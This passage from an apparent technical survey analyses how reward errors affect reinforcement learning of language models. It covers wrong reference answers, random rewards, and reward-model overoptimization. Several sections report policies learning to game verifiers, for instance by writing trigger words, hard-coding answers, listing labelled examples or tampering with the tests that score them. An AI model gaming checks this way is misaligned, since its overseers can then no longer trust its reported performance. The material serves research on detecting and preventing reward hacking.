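| 0.01% / 50% / 50% | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The error helps the first policy. With correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit at first rises 40 times as fast as the good one's, because the policy produces the mediocre response far more often. Soon it produces the mediocre response almost every time. The policy's average reward is then close to 0.8, so the good response has an advantage of only 0.2. Because the good response also has a tiny probability by then, it needs about 170,000 steps to reach 90%, compared with about 400 with the wrong reward.

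The second policy rarely produces the mediocre response, so the error makes no difference. The third almost never produces the good response, so it could have learned quickly only from the difference between mediocre and bad, which the error hides. The good response eventually takes over, but only after about 33,000 steps.

### When an error speeds up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved a general version of the first case. Their theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and a separate logit for each response. One response is the best, one is mediocre but better than the policy's initial average, and all others are below that average. If the best response is rare enough at the start, the policy can take arbitrarily longer to come close to the best reward when rewards are correct than when the mediocre response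 gets the lowest possible reward.

Let p be the initial probability of the best response. With correct rewards, that probability falls until the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time. The gradient nearly vanishes there, so the policy takes at least order p^(−14/13) time to escape, and in the three-response example this time grows roughly as 1/p². With the wrong reward, the policy needs at most order 1/p time.

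The theorem measures the time to reach a near-perfect reward, and by that measure the error in the third row is also beneficial. It would not help a developer who can run only 2,000 steps. The result also depends on each response having its own logit. If the policy represents the good and mediocre responses similarly, learning one can raise the probability of the other, and the mediocre response need not cause a delay.

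Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect.

| Wrong reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets more than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it |
| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong reward below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless |
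| A very improbable response gets any wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets too little | Can be helpful |

The time limit in the fourth row matters because the initial probability the proof requires shrinks exponentially with the length of training. For a long run, the proof guarantees almost nothing, and a policy can still find a rare response with a wrongly high reward and learn to produce it.

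### Judging reward models by accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the highest score. This measure treats all wrong rankings alike. Shang and colleagues tested an alternative that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the rejected responses below the policy's average, since such responses are unlikely to gain probability.

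They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the scores of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. The new measure was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward model would improve a policy most, but its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should. Developers therefore can't rely on either measure to choose a reward model.

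The theory is also relevant to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. But in some cases, such as the third row of the example, the all-or-nothing reward failed and partial credit worked.

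### Wrong answers the policy can and cannot reach

Wrong reference answers in RLVR also differ in how often the policy produces them. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time, gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 20%. If the reference is the wrong answer it gives 30% of the time, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so J for this question is −0.6. If the reference is an answer that the policy never gives, the verifier rejects everything, and the question has no effect on training.

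*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of wrong label active and the second inactive, and defines an inactive label as one to which the policy gives zero probability. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the difference is a matter of degree. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight responses, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears in fewer than one group in a thousand. An inactive label can also become active as the policy changes.

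They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For unreachable labels, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write, and for reachable labels, they used a wrong answer from the model's responses during training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8% before this training.

| Share of wrong labels | Unreachable | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
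| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Reachable labels did more damage at every rate, but the difference was below two points for rates from 30% to 70%. The difference was much larger on tests outside mathematics, where the average at 50% was 57.2% with unreachable labels and 49.1% with reachable ones. At 90%, the policy trained with unreachable labels still gained 11 points from the 80 problems whose labels were correct, while the one trained with reachable labels ended up worse than before training.

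### Training on the model's own mistakes

The wrong answers that a policy reaches most easily are its own common mistakes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model's own most frequent answer to each question as the reference answer, keeping only questions where that answer was supposedly wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct reference answers.

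Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these references and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and for others the checker had failed to match an equivalent form of the answer. They then asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each question, compared the "wrong" references with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the references as a result, leaving 12,769 questions.

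With only wrong references left, the policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct references. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. The policy still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower.

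These wrong references do disproportionate harm because the policy already favours them. During training, the policy's average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones. The errors also persist, so every pass through the data pushes the policy towards the same wrong answer, whereas random flips partly cancel out. The push can also become more one-sided. In the earlier example, if the rewarded wrong answer's share grows from 30% to 80% and the correct answer's share falls to 10%, J for that question drops from −0.6 to −0.89.

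A negative J on every training question should drive accuracy on those questions towards zero, but the damage to other questions is more limited. Accuracy on new questions stayed above its starting level, evidently because learning to present answers properly helped more than learning particular wrong answers hurt.

When Zhu and Kang used completely random references, such as integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Most such references should be harmless because the model would never give them as answers. Accuracy may have fallen because a few guesses matched by chance. With no correct references in the data, those matches would have been the only responses to earn a reward, and GRPO gives a response a very large advantage when it is the only one accepted in its group.

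All five models that Zhu and Kang trained, which had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, performed worse with human errors in database queries. The test set was also a possible source of error, but they used a version with 161 of its 498 examples corrected.

In mathematics, Zhu and Kang also tested other algorithms, including some that change clipping or filter out uninformative groups. These recovered as little of the loss as the forward correction did, and none beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks.

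Methods that look for wrong labels can also fail. In classification, a low loss suggests that a label is right, so some methods train only on low-loss examples. When Yang and colleagues tried this with 50% reachable labels, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 18.1%, because a low loss in GRPO often means only that all the responses received the same verdict. Their own method raised accuracy to 41.9% by replacing a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer was stable and becoming more frequent. Their theorem supporting this method assumes that the correct answer is initially more likely than the wrong label. That is false for the references Zhu and Kang used, where the wrong label was the policy's most common answer.

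*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's most frequent wrong answer as the reference, but reported more favourable results. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, accuracy stayed close to that of clean training with up to 30% wrong references. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong references, while a Llama model fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones. Accuracy described as "close" may still be a few points lower, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Zhu and Kang.

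### The dispute over random rewards

Even rewards that contain no information can improve a policy. Shao and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. This makes J zero, so the policy should not improve, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers have proposed clipping, contamination and model strength as explanations.

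GRPO's clipping limits how much a token's probability can change relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 80% to 96%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward push on rare tokens. The policy may therefore drift towards what it already tends to do. Shao and colleagues argue in the 2026 revision of their paper that this bias explains the gains.

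For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, the model was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. At these accuracies, raising the share from 65% to 90% would add only 8 points, and using code every time would add 11.5. If clipping worked only through this habit, most of the 21.4 points must have come from something else.

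Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, reports in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a run without clipping supported the clipping explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. Two methods that follow the true policy gradient left accuracy unchanged, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good actions, GRPO favoured whichever was initially more likely.

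Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipped part. This is weaker evidence, because with random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, so its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. At those rates, the sum of a bias 17 times smaller would match the ordinary part's sum after about 290 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300.

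According to the contamination explanation, the test problems were already in the model's training data, and almost any further training helps it recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi summarize the main evidence, which comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the model's training data, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

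Results from Shao and colleagues also support the contamination explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 2025 problems may be harder for the model, but correct rewards still clearly outperformed the others on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of answers to particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the contamination explanation without proving it.

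Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the strength of the model. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, and the 7-billion-parameter version made little progress when trained on harder problems. The Llama result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it doesn't exclude contamination, because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1.

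Their theory does not explain the gains either. It measures how much advantage correct responses lose when random rewards replace those of a perfect verifier. If n of G responses are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is small when nearly all are correct. But this is all the advantage the perfect verifier would have given them, so their advantage under random rewards is zero on average. The theory therefore implies a smaller loss for a strong model, but no gain.

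Part of the improvement may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with standard prompts and a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raised its initial accuracy considerably.

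Whatever the cause, a test of noisy rewards on these models needs a run with random rewards for comparison. If correct rewards add 29.1 points and random ones add 21.4, only 7.7 points depend on which answers the verifier accepts. A policy that gains 25 points with a noisy verifier keeps only 3.6 of those 7.7 points, less than half, even though its total gain is 86% of the gain with correct rewards.

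## False positives that the policy learns to produce

If a verifier's errors are random, every wrong response has the same chance of acceptance, so the policy cannot increase its expected reward by replacing one wrong response with another. But if the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to earn the full reward by writing that word, and the false positive rate then depends on how often training leads it to do so.

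Systematic false negatives also change with the policy, but they are less dangerous. For any verifier,

share accepted = accuracy + share accepted though wrong − share rejected though correct.

If a reward model produces no false positives, every response it accepts is correct, so a policy whose responses pass 95% of the time must be right at least 95% of the time. If it produces false positives but no false negatives, the acceptance rate is only an upper bound on accuracy, and a policy that passes 95% of the time might never be right.

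### A controlled test with arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true reward for this task, so they could build errors into a correct verifier and track both the true reward and the flawed one throughout training. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled four responses to each of 64 new problems per step.

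Some of the errors were random, and others depended on the response. In one version, the verifier rejected correct answers if the response contained a common marker for displayed formulas, and in another it rejected them if the marker was missing. Other versions accepted wrong answers close to the right one, or any response that contained a chosen word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

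| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
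| Accepts responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues found that random errors and systematic false negatives delayed learning. Accepting near misses or the word "Certainly" made accuracy plateau, and accepting "python" made it collapse. The pattern was the same with three random seeds, with two other algorithms and, in shorter runs, with a 32-billion-parameter model.

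Noise may have done more than delay some of the OLMo runs. With half of the correct answers rejected at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the clean run, and 500 steps are too few to show whether it would have caught up. The plateaus may also involve less learning than the table suggests. Just sampling at a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random, raised the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%.

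The near-miss runs stalled because the verifier soon accepted almost every answer, which left no differences in reward for the policy to learn from. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier makes fewer errors than the two-sided one, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because it pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating the answer.

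### Why "Certainly" and "python" end differently

A policy that learns to write a trigger word also produces the kind of response in which the model usually writes that word. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policies opened with it and then mostly solved the problem correctly. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, because nothing ran the code.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

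C(t) = the average of A* over sampled responses that contain t,

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, so the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4. If responses containing the trigger are right 30% of the time, C is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25. If they are right only 10% of the time, C is −0.25. The value depends on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on MATH-500 when it wrote code, so "python" might have been a fairly harmless trigger there.

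To test the measure, they sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They used 30 with a positive conditional advantage and about as many with a negative one, and trained a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
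| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in ordinary solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in ordinary solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the problems without the phrase |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly did no harm. Egashira and colleagues attribute this last result to the true reward not reinforcing such phrases. That explanation is incomplete, because the faulty verifier rewards them every time they appear. A likelier explanation is that correct solutions were more common at the start, so they could take over before the phrase spread. A more frequent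 phrase can spread first even if it starts out less common than correct answers, because the same phrase works on every problem, while each problem needs its own answer.

The experiment covers a narrow range of frequencies, with a single run per phrase. It provides little evidence about triggers that appear in one response in ten thousand.

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less harmful. When the verifier accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the trigger. A wrong response with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, which is below the average reward once more than half of the policy's attempts pass. A trigger that always works earns at least the average reward however good the policy becomes.

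The same verifier can also affect different policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But with "Certainly" as the trigger, it plateaued much lower than the base models did, and when the verifier accepted near misses, its accuracy fell at all but the tightest tolerance. This model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

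### Mixing in a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one on some training steps. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. When the trigger was "python", the policy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier on every second step.

In most cases the policies kept writing the trigger anyway. Once every response contains it, the faulty verifier accepts them all and the steps that use that verifier have no effect, so the policy learns only from the correct verifier's steps. It can then pass both verifiers by combining the trigger with a correct solution. This works for "Certainly", but it is harder for a trigger that usually accompanies wrong answers.

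If the correct verifier can check only some responses, it matters which ones. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that was already exploiting the checker in 24% of its responses to programming problems. They had a stronger verifier check about a third of the accepted responses and penalized those it found wrong. When the verifier started with the groups that had the fewest acceptances, exploitation fell to almost zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When it checked groups in random order, 36% to 52% of responses still exploited the checker late in training. Checking the groups with the fewest acceptances removes GRPO's strongest pushes towards wrong responses. But if wrong responses got only the ordinary reward for a rejection, rather than a larger penalty, checking these groups first was no better than checking groups at random.

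### Why systematic false negatives mostly cause delay

A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by giving its correct answers in another form. When the verifier rejected the formula marker, the policies stopped using it and then learned almost normally.

Egashira and colleagues tested a more extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Accuracy then rose for both models, after a longer delay than with the formula marker. Both policies succeeded by the standard of this task, but a user who asks a question in English would probably not be satisfied with either one's answers.

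The policy can escape in this way only if it sometimes produces a correct response in an accepted form. If the verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, the policy gets no reward for solving them and learns nothing from them. False negatives in real checkers can also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in mathematics in which final accuracy was 51.8% with a rule-based checker and 54.5% when a small model reviewed the checker's rejections.

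False negatives can change whether the policy finds a false positive. When the verifier rejected English answers but accepted wrong responses containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and rarely wrote that word, so its training was only delayed. OLMo's training collapsed under the same rules.

### When the wrong share of accepted responses grows

Moya and colleagues derived a general condition for this growth. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. A response is correct with probability p_G, wrong but accepted with probability p_H, and rejected with probability p_N. The acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong is q = p_H/p.

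For each group of responses S, let v_S be the gradient of log p_S, the direction in parameter space that raises the group's probability fastest. The gradient of the acceptance rate is then

g = p_G v_G + p_H v_H = p[(1 − q)v_G + q v_H].

The three probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, which gives g = −(1 − p)v_N. Adding 1 − p times the first expression for g to p times the second yields

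g = p(1 − p)[(v_G − v_N) + q(v_H − v_G)].

Since the parameters move along g, the log-odds of a wrong acceptance, log(p_H/p_G), change at the rate (v_H − v_G) · g. Substituting g gives

p(1 − p)[(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q‖v_H − v_G‖²].

The wrong share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term "hack bias". It is never negative, and it increases with q because wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the acceptances. Growth in wrongly accepted responses can therefore lead to further growth. The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can have either sign. It is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. For example, suppose rejected responses sound hesitant, correct ones fairly confident and wrongly accepted ones very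 confident. An update that makes the policy more confident then favours the wrongly accepted responses most.

In the simplest case, the policy has one response of each kind, each with its own logit. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the wrong share grows if it starts above one half. The table shows how such a policy changes when it starts with 20% correct, 30% wrongly accepted and 50% rejected responses.

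| Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Wrong share of accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 0.63 |
| 86% | 28% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 17% | 83% | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 7% | 93% | 0.001 |

Accuracy first rises along with the wrong share, because the policy is also giving up rejected responses. Writing accuracy as p(1 − q) separates the two effects:

dp_G/dt = (1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt.

The first part is the gain from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as a larger share of the accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while accuracy falls over some stretch of training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. In the example, the loss exceeds the gain once acceptance passes 86%.

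If the policy instead starts with 30% of its responses correct and 20% wrongly accepted, it reaches 93% accuracy by the time 99.9% of responses are accepted. J starts at 0.71 here and 0.63 in the other case, and never becomes negative in either. If the errors were random flips, either starting value would imply steady improvement.

Moya and colleagues found that, in simulations where responses have features in common, the wrong share can grow from a lower starting point. Accuracy improved when the initial wrong share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. The condition describes only the current policy, because the vectors change as the policy learns. Applying the condition also requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

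### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

Outside such controlled settings, a persistent false positive does not always spread. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python problems from MBPP, using five seeds and a preregistered analysis plan. Zhang rewarded one group of policies using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang then scored both groups on held-out problems with the larger kind of test set.

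After 400 steps, the policies trained on the original tests had received 8.37 points more training reward, but their held-out accuracy was only 0.20 points lower. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

The wrong programs apparently had no common feature for the policy to learn. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes, in what looked like real attempts to solve the problem. The updates that favour such programs may be almost the same as those that favour correct ones. If v_H equals v_G in the growth condition, both terms are zero and the wrong share stays constant. Nobody has measured these vectors for the MBPP policies,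 so this remains a conjecture.

The average may also hide worse performance on some problems. On held-out problems whose original tests were leaky, the policies trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, but this result was exploratory, and a second model family showed the reverse. The study covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for up to 800 steps.

### Verifiers that policies did exploit

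*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) separates learned exploitation from errors present from the start by counting only increases during training. A type of wrong answer counts if its share of responses is at least 5 percentage points above its initial share at two consecutive evaluations. By this standard, Zhang's leaky tests would not be a case of learned exploitation, but several other verifiers would.

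*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model must find a rule that explains labelled examples. The usual checker tests only whether the answer gives the right labels, so a list of the examples with their labels passes. A stricter checker renames the objects first, so a real rule still passes but a list fails.

They trained Olmo-3-7B once with each checker for about 500 steps. In the run with the usual checker, the rewards from the two checkers rose together until about step 250, so a developer who stopped comparing them after 200 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The usual checker's reward then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, leaving them about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by the end. No gap appeared in the run with the stricter checker.

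Released models differed widely in how often they gave answers to the same puzzles that passed only the usual checker. GPT-5 nano did so on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 on one and GPT-4o on none. Olmo 3 32B never did so, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did so on 13 of all 1,000 puzzles. The Olmo comparison supports the view that longer training makes exploitation more likely. The other differences are weaker evidence because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models.

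Judging models can fail more completely. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a judge that accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's responses ended up as one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. In a third study, researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

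Some policies fail to find a loophole that others exploit. When models could tamper with the tests that scored them, only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first trained on example solutions, about 1% of which contained the exploit. Two of these, both from the Qwen family, then began to exploit the tests within 100 steps, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, rarely or never did.

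### What error rates measured before training can predict

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. For the same initial policy, onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of responses per problem and the random seed.

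In one of the two settings, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at the start. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate. An average error rate counts both kinds together, although only hard-coding gives the policy a shortcut it can reuse.

Sampling more responses per problem averages out random label flips, but when the policy can learn to produce false positives, it makes the policy more likely to find a rare exploit. Deng and colleagues saw exploitation take over earlier as a result.

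Their simulator predicts the onset by modelling how rewards on one problem change behaviour on others. Fitted to ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset for a larger model with an average error of 11%. Predicting it from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 24%. But the simulator needs earlier runs in the same environment and a way to detect the exploit, so it can't warn of a loophole nobody has noticed.

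Measurements taken before training can show which problems will produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs accepted during training that were wrong, but it did not predict whether the false rewards would reduce accuracy.

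J is informative when the policy cannot learn what triggers the errors. The leaky MBPP tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and accuracy improved, as the theory of random flips predicts for a positive J. The initial J can be badly misleading when the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the errors. Both policies learned the task with the verifier that rejected English, even though its J started close to 0. With the verifier that accepted "python", they lost almost all their accuracy despite an initial J much closer to 1.

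Measuring J again during training, on the policy's own responses, would reveal the change, because J falls towards 0 as the policy learns to trigger false positives. But it would not distinguish a plateau from a collapse. Once every response contains the trigger, J is 0 whether the policy writes "Certainly" before a correct solution or "python" before an invented one.

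## Optimizing against the fixed errors of a learned reward model

A learned reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are fixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. A policy can exploit this error much as it can exploit a trigger in a verifier. But fixed errors reduce the benefit of optimization even when they follow no pattern, because choosing the response with the highest score favours responses whose scores are too high.

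### How selection favours overrated responses

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of optimizing against fixed errors. A developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Suppose the true rewards of the responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds to each a fixed error drawn independently from the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

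The highest of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring sample's observed score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for half of that average. The sample's true reward therefore averages 1.77, compared with 2.51 if there were no errors. Reaching 2.51 with this reward model would take about 3,000 samples.

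Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true reward and the error are normal and independent, and the error averages zero, then

E[r* | r] = E[r*] + (r − E[r*]) · Var(r*) / [Var(r*) + Var(error)].

The fraction, here one half, measures how far the true reward shrinks towards the average. The table continues the example. It gives KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

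| n | KL divergence | True reward without errors | Observed score with errors | True reward with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

If the errors were resampled for each score, averaging four scores per response would raise the gain at n = 100 from 1.77 to 2.24, but it does not reduce fixed errors.

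The same difference appears in reinforcement learning. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses and the policy trains on it for a long time without a KL penalty. Resampled errors average out, so the policy should settle on the best response, with a true reward of 2.51. With fixed errors, it settles on the response the reward model scores highest, and its true reward averages 1.77 however long it trains. A policy that trains on many prompts rarely sees the same response twice, so errors without a pattern act more like resampled ones, whereas best-of-n selects for these errors on every prompt.

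### When extreme errors are common

In this example, more optimization always raises the true reward, but more slowly than it should. This holds because the errors are normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens with other distributions when the true reward is bounded.

Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time, and the reward model's score is the true reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) plus an independent error. A score of 10 can come from a correct answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. The score is good evidence of a correct answer only if an error of 9 is much more likely than an error of 10.

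| Distribution of errors (scale 1) | Likelihood of an error of 9 relative to 10 | Share correct at a score of 10 | Share correct as the score grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13,000 | >99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 40% | 40% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 | 27% | 20% |

If the errors follow a Student's t-distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the error, a very high score is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Best-of-n therefore helps at first, but accuracy falls back to 20% as n grows. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward peaked and then fell before n reached 512 for t-distributions with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at 512, because the decline starts later when extreme errors are rarer.

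A KL penalty discourages a policy from favoring responses that are rare under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this does not prevent the policy from exploiting reward model errors if the observed reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, for any M and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average observed reward above M.

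To construct such a policy, take all responses that score above t and raise their total probability to c/t. They then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(r > t)],

which approaches zero as t grows, because for a heavy-tailed reward ln[1/P(r > t)] grows more slowly than t.

For example, let P(r > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 100,000. The starting policy produces responses with reward above t with probability 10⁻¹⁵. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds 15 to the average observed reward, with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats from the starting policy. If the reward had a normal distribution, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 0.07 standard deviations. The new policy behaves as before 99.99% of the time, so its true reward barely changes unless the rare responses are extremely good or bad. Kwa and colleagues call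 this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

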